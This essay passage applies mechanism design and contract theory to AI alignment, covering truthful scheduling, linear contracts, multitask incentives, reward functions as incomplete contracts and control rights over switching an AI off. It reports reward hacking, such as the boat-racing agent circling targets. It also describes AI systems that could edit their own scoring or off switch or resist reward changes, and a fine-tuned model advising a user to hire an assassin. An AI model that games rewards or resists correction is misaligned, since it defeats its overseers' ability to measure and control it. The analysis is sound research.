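Neither kind of market could work if participants could alter the mechanism while it ran. Telecommunications firms lobbied over the auction rules before 1994, but once bidding opened they could only bid, withdraw or stay silent. A hospital can submit a dishonest ranking, but it cannot edit the matching program. In Hurwicz's notation, agents choose only their messages, and the designer chooses *h*, the rule that turns messages into outcomes. An AI system with access to the software that scores its work, or to the switch that stops it, may be able to choose part of *h*. A proof that truth is the best message under a fixed rule does not cover an agent that can change the rule.

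## Scheduling on machines whose owners may lie, and contracts that can be computed

Even if every station owner had been honest, the FCC could not have used Vickrey's auction to buy back spectrum, because the optimisation problem was too large to solve. Researchers in algorithmic game theory look for rules that self-interested people have no reason to manipulate and that a computer can carry out in a reasonable time.

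Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001) helped found the field. They pointed out that designers of network protocols usually assume every computer will follow instructions unless it is faulty or malicious. But computers on the internet belong to many different owners, who will set them to do whatever benefits the owners most. A protocol for such a network therefore needs payments as well as instructions.

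### Five jobs on five machines

In their main example, a designer has a set of jobs to schedule on *n* machines and wants the last job to finish as early as possible. Only a machine's owner knows how long the machine takes for each job. Running the machine costs the owner one unit of money per hour, so the owner's gain is the payment minus the hours it runs.

Suppose each of five jobs takes 1 hour on machine A and 1.01 hours on any of four other machines. The quickest schedule puts one job on each machine and finishes in 1.01 hours. Nisan and Ronen's rule instead gives each job to the machine with the lowest reported time and pays its owner the second-lowest reported time. This is a separate second-price auction for each job, with the lowest bid winning.

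As in Vickrey's auction, an owner's report affects which jobs she wins but not what she is paid for them, so she does best to tell the truth. The owner of A wins all five jobs, receives 5.05 and works for 5 hours, which leaves her 0.05. All the owners report honestly, but the work takes 5 hours while four machines stand idle.

If the other machines were almost as fast as A, the rule's schedule would take almost five times as long as the best one. With *n* machines, it never takes more than *n* times as long. In the worst case, one machine does every job, which takes the sum of the jobs' shortest possible times on any machine, and no schedule can finish in less than an *n*th of that sum.

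In general, no payments can keep owners honest if the designer simply computes the quickest schedule from their reports. Under a truthful rule, an owner's payment for a given set of jobs can depend only on the other owners' reports. If two of her own reports brought her the same jobs at different prices, she would always send the one that paid more. A truthful rule therefore in effect offers each owner a price list for sets of jobs and gives her the set that brings her the largest gain.

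Suppose two machines each need 1 hour for any of four jobs, and a truthful rule gives each machine two of them. The first machine then becomes almost instantaneous on its own two jobs and very slightly slower on the other two. Its owner's price list stays the same because the second owner's report has not changed. Her current jobs are now more attractive than before relative to any other set, so she keeps them. The second machine still works for 2 hours, although moving one of its jobs to the first machine would finish everything in just over 1 hour. Nisan and Ronen used this argument, with a variation for uneven splits, to prove that no truthful rule can guarantee a finishing time within a factor smaller than 2 of the best possible.

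### The conjecture and its proof

They conjectured that no deterministic truthful rule could guarantee a factor below *n*. If so, their simple job-by-job auction was already as good as any such rule in the worst case. Other researchers raised the proven lower bound on the factor from 2 to 2.41 and then to 2.61, where it stayed for more than a decade. *Improved Lower Bounds for Truthful Scheduling* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2020) raised it to 3. A later result showed that the bound grows at least in proportion to the square root of *n*, and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proved the full conjecture.

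They look for cases in which one central machine does work that it should share. Each of the other *n* − 1 machines can do a different job in *z* hours, and the central machine is the only realistic alternative for each of these jobs. They show that under any truthful rule, in some such case, the central machine gets all *n* − 1 jobs even though they take it about (*n* − 1)*z* hours. One more job, which takes *z* hours and which only the central machine can do, brings its total to about *nz* hours, whereas sharing the work would have finished everything in *z* hours.

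The proof allows the designer unlimited computation, so the whole loss comes from the need to keep owners honest. Rules that make random choices can do better, and Nisan and Ronen found one for two machines that guarantees an average factor of 7/4. For many machines, however, the best guarantees that Christodoulou and colleagues list grow in proportion to *n*. These results all describe the worst case. When machine speeds come from suitable probability distributions, the job-by-job auction falls behind the best schedule by a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of *n*.

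### Paying after the work is done

The conjecture applies to rules that set payments from reports alone. Nisan and Ronen also studied a designer who sees how long each job actually took and pays afterwards. The designer pays each owner for the hours her machine worked, plus a bonus that is larger when the whole schedule finishes sooner. In one version the bonus equals the time her machine saves.

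In the five-job example, the other four machines would need 2.02 hours without A. The owner of A therefore gets 1 for her hour of work, plus a bonus of 1.01. If she pretends that A needs 3 hours per job, the designer leaves A out and she gets nothing. If she takes the job but lets it run for 1.5 hours, the compensation covers the extra time, but her bonus drops to 0.52. Her interests now match the designer's, so she reports honestly and works at full speed, and the jobs finish in 1.01 hours.

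The difficulty is now computational, because finding the quickest schedule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of jobs grows. Programmers usually use an approximate method in such cases, but Nisan and Ronen proved that doing so here removes the owners' incentive to be honest. An owner who sees that the approximate method will miss the best schedule can sometimes make it find that schedule by claiming that her machine is very slow at certain jobs. The designer can't catch her, because her machine never runs those jobs. Nisan and Ronen did find a fast rule that keeps owners honest and comes as close as the designer likes to the best schedule, but it only works for a fixed number of machines and job times within known bounds.

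### A guarantee against unknown actions

The scheduler knows that an owner can run a job either quickly or slowly. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015), the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions. She suspects that there are others but cannot say how likely they are. She sees only the output, so the agent's pay can depend only on that. She judges each contract by the worst result it could bring her.

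Suppose she pays the agent a fixed share *s* of the output. Let *y* be the expected output of whatever the agent ends up doing, *c* its cost to the agent, and *U* the utility that the agent could get from the best action she knows about. Then

*sy* ≥ *sy* − *c* ≥ *U*

The first step holds because actions never have a negative cost. The second holds because the agent would not choose an unknown action that left him worse off than a known one. The principal keeps (1 − *s*)*y*, which is (1 − *s*)/*s* times the agent's pay, so she receives at least

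((1 − *s*)/*s*) × *U*

Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces 100 and costs the agent 25. If she gives the agent half the output, the agent can get 50 − 25 = 25 from that action and will choose another only if it yields at least as much. Because they split output equally, she is also sure of at least 25. She gets 50 if the agent takes the known action. In the worst case, the agent takes an action she doesn't know about that costs nothing and produces only 50, which leaves her with 25. Giving the agent 40% would guarantee her 22.5, and giving 60% would guarantee about 23.3. The share that gives her the highest guarantee is the square root of the ratio of cost to output, which here is √(25/100), or one half.

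Carroll proved that no other single contract, however complicated, gives the principal a better guarantee than the best fixed share. She knows for certain only how well the agent can do for himself, and a fixed share is the most effective way to use that knowledge to guarantee herself minimum earnings. Offering a menu of contracts does not improve the guarantee, but choosing a contract at random can, as Carroll suspected and later work confirmed.

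The guarantee depends on two further assumptions. One is limited liability, meaning that the agent never pays the principal. If he could pay her, she would do better to sell him the whole project for 75 and let him keep all the output. The other is that the agent has little to gain from bad behaviour beyond his pay. If some unknown action would bring him a private benefit worth 24, the best share would rise to 70% and the principal's guarantee would drop to 9. If the private benefit could reach 75, no contract would guarantee her anything. Carroll warns that the model does not suit cases in which the agent might steal all the output.

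### Which contracts a computer can find

Carroll's principal needs only a square root. A principal who knows every action and its odds can aim higher, but she has more to calculate. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, illustrate this with an agent who has three possible actions:

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 |
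|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

For each action, linear programming finds the lowest payments that would make the agent choose it. The principal then picks the action that leaves her the most. Here the best contract pays 3 if the reward is 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent expects a gain of 0.5 from either action 2 or action 3, and the model assumes he breaks ties in the principal's favour. She keeps 3.5 on average, while no fixed share would earn her more than 3.

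Suppose the agent also has a fourth action that the principal has overlooked. It costs him nothing and yields 7 with probability slightly above one in six, and 0 otherwise. Under the optimal contract he prefers this action, and her profit falls to about 0.67, whereas a half share would have guaranteed her 1. Dütting and colleagues describe other weaknesses of optimal contracts, which can pay the agent less for a better result and can perform badly when the probabilities are slightly wrong.

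Paul Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen showed in 2019 that if the agent has *n* actions, the optimal contract can earn the principal up to *n* times as much as the best contract that pays the agent a fixed share. But the gap gets that large only if there are many actions and they differ enormously in both expected reward and cost, because it grows only with the logarithm of the spread in either.

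Fixed shares are also much easier to learn by trial and error. A principal who sets the share slightly too high loses only a little, whereas a small mistake in a more complicated contract can make the agent switch to a much worse action. In 2023 Banghua Zhu and colleagues measured the total profit a principal forgoes over many rounds, compared with using the best contract of the same kind throughout. This loss grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3 for fixed shares, and to a power of at least 11/12 for general contracts with ten possible outcomes. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 10,000 for fixed shares and more than 300,000 for general contracts.

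Teams raise a different problem, because each member can rely on the others. In one example, a project worth 1 succeeds with probability 0.6 if one person works on it and 0.9 if two do, and effort costs each person 0.1. One worker alone will work for a sixth of the project's value, paid on success, which leaves the principal 0.5 on average. In a team of two, each worker's effort adds only 0.3 to the chance of success, so each needs a third of the value, and the principal keeps 0.3 on average. She is better off without the second worker, although his effort would add three times what it costs. Choosing the best team from a long list of candidates is NP-hard even when their contributions add up, but in that case fast methods can get as close to the best team as the principal likes.

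A single agent who can combine several actions creates similar difficulties. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) reports fast methods for finding the best contract when the actions reinforce each other, and for some well-behaved kinds of substitutes. For diminishing returns in general, unless P = NP, no fast method that can only look up the success rates of particular combinations can guarantee a contract within any fixed factor of the best. Even a principal who can ask which combination is best at any given set of prices may need exponentially many questions to find the exact best contract, whether or not P = NP.

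### An agent with the wrong odds

In all these models the principal and the agent agree about how likely each result is. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The agent makes a series of decisions using a mistaken model of how the world responds, while the principal knows the true odds.

A principal in this position can profit from the agent's mistakes. Suppose both know that effort costs the agent 4 and leads to an ordinary success half the time. A payment of 8 for success is just enough to make effort worthwhile, and costs the principal 4 on average. Now suppose the agent also believes that effort brings a spectacular success one time in four, when the true figure is one in twenty. The principal can promise 16 for a spectacular success and nothing for an ordinary one. The agent expects to receive 4 and accepts, but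 the principal pays only 0.8 on average. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulations. When the two models differed, the principal promised more, paid less and ended up better off, while the agent earned less than it expected.

In a second set of simulations, the principal did not know the agent's model and had to infer it from the agent's choices, starting from 300 candidates. With three decisions per round, she reliably identified the right model over 200 rounds. With only one, she sometimes settled on a wrong model, and even small errors could cause large losses. The method has no theoretical guarantee yet. It also doesn't address hidden action, since the principal must know the cost of every action and see which one the agent takes. Someone who deploys an AI system because it predicts better than she does is in the opposite position, since her model is more likely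 to be the mistaken one.

### When the agent is an AI system

Testers find only some of what an AI system can do, so whoever deploys it is in much the same position as Carroll's principal. A fixed share protects her against abilities the testers missed, because her guarantee depends on how much the agent can earn for itself, and extra abilities can only increase that amount. They can still leave her with less than she expected, as in the earlier example, where she could end up with 25 instead of 50.

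The guarantee also requires an agent that wants to be paid. That assumption is reasonable when the agent is the company that supplies the AI. Dütting and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge a subscription or a price per token (a short piece of text). They suggest tying the price of an AI marketing agent to profit or audience engagement instead. A supplier that earned a share of the profit would have a reason to make the system work well, but the contract would influence the system only as far as the supplier could control it.

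Developers can also reward the system itself, but this reward is a number that guides training or the choice of output, so increasing it costs them no money. They can therefore exaggerate the user's values when they set it, and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can serve the user better. In its example, a language model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, because the system is also penalized for departing from the original model's behavior. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69%, and the user's average value goes from 1.23 to 1.69. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward in their setting gives the maximum to every answer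 the user values above a certain threshold and nothing to any answer below it.

Carroll's inequality gives a similar result if reward costs the principal nothing. She then keeps all the output, and *s* can be larger than 1. In the example with an output of 100 and a cost of 25, the inequality becomes

*y* ≥ 100 − 25/*s*

She is guaranteed 75 when *s* is 1 and 97.5 when *s* is 10. A large enough reward would even outweigh a private benefit from bad behaviour. This assumes that the system acts to get reward, as an employee works for wages, but training with rewards does not ensure that it will.

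It also assumes that the reward is proportional to the real output. Wang and colleagues cap rewards because very strong ones encourage reward hacking, in which a model scores highly with poor or incoherent answers. A system that can do this no longer receives a share of *y*, so its gain is not *sy* − *c* and the second step of Carroll's argument fails. Raising *s* then only gives the system more reason to pursue the score.

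## Paying an agent when only part of the work is measured

Carroll's principal can see everything the agent produces, but many employers can see only part of it. A school can count correct answers in a test but has no good way to measure curiosity. Similarly, the designer of a reward function, the rule that gives an AI system a number for what it does, can score only the features of its behaviour that someone has managed to quantify. Economists have found that an employer in this position should often tie little or none of the agent's pay to the part she can measure.

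### One task and a noisy measure

In the basic model of hidden action, the agent has a single task and chooses how much effort, *t*, to put into it. The principal sees only his output, which equals *t* plus random noise with mean zero and variance *v*. She pays him a fixed wage plus a share *a* of the output. Effort costs him *ct*²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last, and *c* is the rate at which the difficulty rises.

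Another unit of effort brings the agent *a* and costs him *ct*, so he stops at *t* = *a*/*c*. A larger share makes him work harder, but it also makes his pay depend more on luck. If *r* measures his dislike of risk, the uncertainty is as bad for him as a certain loss of *ra*²*v*/2. The principal has to make up for this loss and for his effort, or he will turn the job down. She therefore does best to choose the share that maximises what the two of them gain together, which is output minus the costs of effort and risk:

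*a*/*c* − *a*²/(2*c*) − *ra*²*v*/2

This is largest at

*a* = 1/(1 + *rcv*)

When *r*, *c* and *v* all equal 1, the best share is one half. The agent then produces 0.5 on average, and he and the principal together gain 0.25 after the costs of effort and risk. If he kept all the output, he would produce 1, but effort and risk would each cost 0.5, leaving no gain. The best share rises to 1 only if the agent does not mind risk or the measure has no noise. The principal then in effect sells him the project for a fixed price.

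Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, defend paying a constant share, rather than a bonus for reaching a target, with a result they had proved four years earlier. If the agent works over a period, luck affects his results throughout, and he can see how he is doing, the best contract depends only on the final total and pays the same amount for each unit. A target bonus would tempt him to relax if he was ahead and to give up if he was far behind.

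### Two tasks and one measure

The formula does not explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when output can be measured well. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that most jobs have several parts, and a worker must divide his attention among them. They also drop the assumption that people work only for money. Their agent works willingly up to some limit, and within that limit he is happy to divide his time as the principal asks.

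Suppose the limit is ten hours and the job has two tasks. The value of the work is the product of the hours spent on each, so neither task is useful alone. The principal can measure only the first. If she pays a flat wage and asks for an even split, she gets 5 × 5 = 25. If she adds a piece rate for the first task, however small, the agent spends all ten hours on that task and she gets 10 × 0 = 0. Any extra hours he works for the money also go to the first task and add nothing.

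This result does not depend on risk. The best piece rate is still zero when the measure is perfect and the agent does not mind risk, even though the single-task formula would then set his share at 1.

Most jobs are less extreme. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value of a little more work on the measured and the unmeasured task, and let *k* be the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best piece rate is then

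*a* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂)/(1 + *rc*′*v*)

where *c*′ is the slope of his marginal effort cost once he has rearranged his other work. The denominator is the same trade-off between effort and risk as before. The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. In the ten-hour example *k* is 1, and at an even split another hour on either task is worth 5, so the rate is zero. If the measured task makes the other one easier, *k* is negative, and the principal should pay more than she would if the measured task were the whole job.

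This casts doubt on tying the house builder's pay to a low heating bill, because the builder may spend more time on insulation and less on wiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often include such rewards, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality.

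Their best-known example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect creative thinking and writing. Teachers can also tamper with the measure itself. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

### Restricting the agent instead

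A principal who cannot safely reward the work she wants can instead make the agent's other activities less attractive. Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 10 to his employer, and *h* hours on a private sideline are worth 16*h* − 2*h*² to him. The employer can ban the sideline but cannot limit the hours he spends on it. If he earns a commission of 8 per hour of work, he stops after two hours on the sideline, because any more time there would bring him less than the commission. The sideline is then worth 24 to him and displaces work worth 20, so an agreement that allows it can leave both better off. On a flat wage, he spends four hours on the sideline, which is worth 32 to him but displaces work worth 40, so a ban is better.

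Employees whose work is hard to measure should therefore have weak incentives and strict rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that much bureaucratic rigidity is a sensible response to this problem. For an AI system whose reward leaves out something important, the equivalent of a strict rule would be to withhold a tool or a permission.

Employers can also assign each task to a different agent. Two agents on flat wages who each split ten hours evenly between the tasks produce 10 × 10 = 100. If one agent does only the measured task, the employer can pay him a piece rate without drawing his effort away from the other task. If he then works twelve hours, the total rises to 12 × 10 = 120, less the cost of his extra effort. But this works only when the tasks can be separated, and an employer can't assign a factory worker's speed to one person and his care to another.

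Many electronics companies employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent representatives in others. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. This fits the theory, which offers two possible explanations. Firms may employ salespeople directly so that they don't neglect customers' goodwill, which is hard to measure, or so that they don't sell other companies' products on the side.

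### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI system by rewarding what it does, and the reward function works much like a piece rate. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding the points it scored along the course. The system learned to circle a group of targets and never finished the race. Scoring points and finishing the race were separate tasks, though the designers had thought of them as one, and the reward covered only scoring.

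Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this case to argue that a reward function is an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, courts cannot verify some facts, and the parties may prefer to settle a matter later, when they know more. Each reason has a counterpart in AI. Designers overlook side effects, engineering is expensive, nobody knows how to teach a system some goals, and developers expect to revise the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

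"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies the multitask model's advice to weaken rewards for what is easy to measure. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may drive less considerately, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score. The paper also borrows the idea of "selling the firm to the agent" from the theory of property rights. A system that tags photographs could be rewarded for the growth of the whole social network and for avoiding bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. This would have penalized Google's software more heavily for labeling Black people as gorillas, as it once did. Other ideas in the paper apply to more strategic systems, which might resist a change of reward and have to be "bought out" of the old one, as a contractor is when a client changes the plans. The paper also suggests that a system's willingness to ask for human input could reveal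 how well its goals match people's, since a badly aligned system loses more when humans intervene. A simple count of requests would not work, because such a system could ask only about things that did not matter to it. The paper also draws on control rights, which settle who decides when a contract has no answer.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the more important lesson comes from legal scholars. They borrow an example from Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If there is a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function has no term for vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it. Courts and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she knows she might lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke the vase. She would probably also feel guilty.

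They consider writing a community's norms into the robot as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, and wrong again if the patients held the vase sacred. A robot would instead need to predict what the people around it would condemn, and count that against an action. A current language model can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase, but it is harder to make that prediction influence the model's actions enough. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, still treat it as an open question how to build AI agents that can use shared norms to fill gaps in agreements, as people do.

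### The cost of leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about incomplete rewards. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, but the reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the system can improve one attribute only by worsening another.

Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The feed's value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. After that, the reward keeps rising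 but the total falls, reaching about 14 when diversity and well-being are at zero.

The loss stops there because the attributes in this example cannot go below zero. The theorem covers cases in which at least one omitted attribute can fall much further. In those cases, optimising any fixed, incomplete reward will eventually push people's utility below any given level. This holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or bad. The condition fails if, for example, people would accept unlimited losses in one attribute in return for ever greater gains in another.

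Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two changes can prevent the loss. The first is to make the system leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged, which is a very strict version of a limit on outside activities. The second is to let people keep revising the reward so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. In the feed example, they would begin with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5. Revision works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, people can guarantee no better outcome than they would get by switching it off at once. The system must also let people change the reward, so this remedy depends on corrigibility.

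The theorem describes the limiting case, in which a system never stops optimising and nobody revises its reward. It cannot be used to estimate how much harm a given amount of training will do.

### Reward design as the principal's problem

Later work has brought these models closer to economics. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places the omitted-attributes theorem and the multitask model in a single framework where a principal designs rewards from imperfect measures. Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model directly to AI systems. It replaces the cost of effort with a fixed budget, such as the computation available for an answer, which the system divides among the dimensions of quality. The reward covers only some of these dimensions. The system's behaviour reflects a mixture of the reward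 and the designer's true goal, with weight *λ* on the reward.

They prove that such a system will always neglect the unmeasured dimensions to some degree and that the designer will be worse off as a result. But the loss can be small. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the reward covers only one of them, at its correct value, *λ* is one half, and quality is the square root of effort. With 10 units of effort to divide, the system puts 8 into the measured dimension and 2 into the other. Total quality is 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split, a loss of about 5%. In the ten-hour example, all the value was lost because neither task was worth anything without the other.

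Wang and Huang also propose an index that developers could compute before they release a system. It divides the weight a dimension has in the system's behaviour by the weight it should have. Developers can often read the reward's part of this calculation from the reward model, whereas an employer can only guess how an employee will respond to a bonus. People still need to state what each dimension is worth, so the index misses any dimension nobody has thought of. Wang and Huang also mistakenly claim, based on the index, that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward falls short of its true value. Effort depends on how the weights compare with each other, so if the reward in the example above were 10% too low, the measured dimension would still receive 7.8 of the 10 units.

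They argue that giving a system more tools makes measurement harder because each tool can interact with every other. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If every tool and every pair needs its own check, and developers can run only five checks per tool, they cover 91% of the required checks with ten tools and 10% with a hundred. These percentages don't account for how much each check matters, so coverage could fall a long way while the most important checks remained in place.

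Haichuan Wang and colleagues used an example of politically slanted answers to show that exaggerated rewards can serve a user better. They treat reward design as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes the best reply, as a principal and an agent do with a contract. The leader chooses the reward, and the language model responds with the mix of answers that earns the most reward after a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty takes the place of effort cost, but the leader does not have to compensate the model for it.

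Wang and colleagues show that the best threshold between fully rewarded and unrewarded answers equals the average value the user receives once the model has adapted to that threshold. In the example of the slanted answers, the threshold is 1.69. To estimate it for a new prompt, they sample ten answers from the original model, score them and search for the threshold that satisfies this condition.

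They tested a smoothed version of the rule on two models of about eight billion parameters, with prompts from two public collections called HH-RLHF and SHP. They did not retrain the models but used the reward to steer each answer as the model wrote it. With one steering method, the average scores were as follows:

| Model and prompts | No steering | Unshaped reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
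| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Steering itself produced most of the improvement, and shaping the reward added between 0.10 and 0.32. With a second steering method, on Qwen and the SHP prompts, simply capping the reward lowered the score from 3.10 to 2.96, while shaping raised it to 3.37. The same reward models guided and scored these answers, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare them. On average, GPT-4 rated answers from the shaped reward at least as good as those from the unshaped reward 66.83% of the time. That figure includes ties, so two identical systems would score 100%, which makes it weak evidence that users would notice a difference.

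A designer should weaken rewards according to the multitask model but exaggerate them according to the Stackelberg model. The advice differs because Wang and colleagues assume that the reward model captures everything the user values and that the only obstacle is the original model's tendencies. If the reward model leaves something out, exaggerating its rewards makes the system put even less effort into what is missing. A designer therefore needs some idea of how complete her measure is before deciding how strongly to reward it.

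*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that a system can almost completely abandon unrewarded work. In its experiment, two language-model agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, through an inspection that requires it to pay a fee and give up a small task of its own. It can then post a warning. The score rewards good final choices and charges for inspections. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite the instructions of the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise this score. The share of games in which both agents chose correctly rose from 22.2% to 100%, while inspections fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

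The new instructions relied on a pattern in the practice games, where the unsafe option always looked best. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. He then trained models by replaying pairs of games that differed only in the hidden fact and crediting each inspection with the improvement it caused. These models kept inspecting whether or not the pattern held. This method measures the contribution of the neglected work, which is possible in a small game whose designer knows the hidden fact.

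### An agent without wages

Employees get tired, dislike risk and want money, but it isn't obvious that any of this is true of a trained model. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design an AI agent's reward so that it has no reason to shirk. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a personal AI agent a cost of effort of the same form as the *ct*²/2 above, but other parameters in its model, such as the agent's patience, describe the system's behavior rather than its feelings. An agent with no income to lose has no reason to mind risk in its pay. With *r* equal to zero, the single-task formula gives full-strength incentives, and much of what economists have learned about balancing effort against risk becomes irrelevant.

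The multitask result still holds for an AI system because it requires only that several tasks compete for a limited resource, not that the agent gets tired or fears risk. An answer has a limited length and the system has limited computation to spend on it, so Wang and Huang's fixed budget is a reasonable substitute for the ten hours.

The flat wage is harder to apply to AI systems. It works for the human agent because he will work ten hours anyway and follow instructions about how to use them. A constant reward teaches an AI system nothing, so its behavior stays the same. In the example of the slanted answers, it would still give the slanted answer 90% of the time. Weak rewards therefore make sense only if the system already does the unmeasured work reasonably well, perhaps because of earlier training.

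Language models respond to incentives described to them, though not always as the theory predicts. Malenfant fixed the behaviour of one agent in his game and varied the inspection fee and the other agent's share of the team's gain. Inspecting always helped the team, but the inspecting agent gained only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the fee. Over 3,015 decisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched between not inspecting and inspecting almost exactly at that threshold, with an average error of 0.013. Anthropic's Fable 5 inspected in 97.9% of the cases in which it would lose by doing so, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. Both Anthropic models could work out the payoffs perfectly, and in their written explanations they sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent.

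Fable 5 behaved less generously in the full game, where both agents made their own choices. Its inspection rate fell from 55.6% when inspections were free to 5.6% when the fee was 0.15, although the pair would have done better by inspecting at any fee up to 0.30. An economist who estimated its preferences from one version of the game would have poorly predicted its behavior in the other.

The deepest difference, which the house example raised, is that training changes what the agent wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that designers set an AI system's goal, but argue that a conflict of interest still arises once the system starts to pursue a reward that differs from what people value. Training can also have unintended effects. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. The language model also began to give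 bad advice on unrelated matters, and suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. The multitask model leaves out such effects. A bonus for test scores changes how a teacher spends the day, but the model assumes that her other preferences stay the same.

Pay also affects behavior only while it is offered. If a school abolishes its test bonus, its teachers can return to essays and discussion the next day. Developers usually stop rewarding a model before they release it, but what it learned from the rewards remains. Changing the reward function then has no effect unless they train the model again.

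## Who can switch the agent off: control rights and the off-switch game

After an AI system is released, people who dislike what it does can no longer correct it by changing its rewards, but they can try to switch it off. Economists have studied the related question of who should decide when a business contract doesn't cover a situation. An employee who is overruled usually complies or leaves, and alignment researchers want to know what would make a capable machine comply.

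### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

In the summer of 1983, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart tried to explain why one firm would ever buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Mechanism design did not help, because it implied that the quantity traded should depend on what both firms report about their costs and demand, so neither firm should have authority over it. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, recalls that they made progress once they dropped the assumption that the contract covers everything. Somebody must then decide whatever the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart called the right to make those decisions the residual control right, and they proposed that owning an asset means holding that right over it.

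Hart's example is a power plant that could be built beside a coal mine. A long-term contract can fix the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but it cannot list every impurity that may one day matter. Suppose ash becomes a problem after ten years. Coal with a lot of ash costs less to mine but more to burn. If the contract does not mention ash, the mine may supply this coal and charge heavily for anything cleaner. Economists call this hold-up, and the mine can do it because the plant would have to pay a great deal to bring coal from elsewhere.

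A plant owner who foresees hold-up may build at a distance from any one mine. Suppose building next door would save 10 in transport, but the owner expects the mine to extract 12 from her later. She builds elsewhere, and the saving is lost. If she buys the mine first, she can order cleaner coal, so she builds next door. However, the mine's manager now needs her permission to try a new idea, and she can demand part of the gain. If his ideas would have been worth 15 and he stops looking for them, the purchase loses more than it saves. Control rights should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more, provided that no contract can specify that investment.

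Buying the mine gives the plant's owner control over the mine but not over its manager. If nobody else can run the mine, the manager can demand a huge raise before switching to cleaner coal, and the owner has gained little. A company with an undisputed right to switch off an AI system would be in the same position if it could not operate without the system.

### Control that moves, and control in name only

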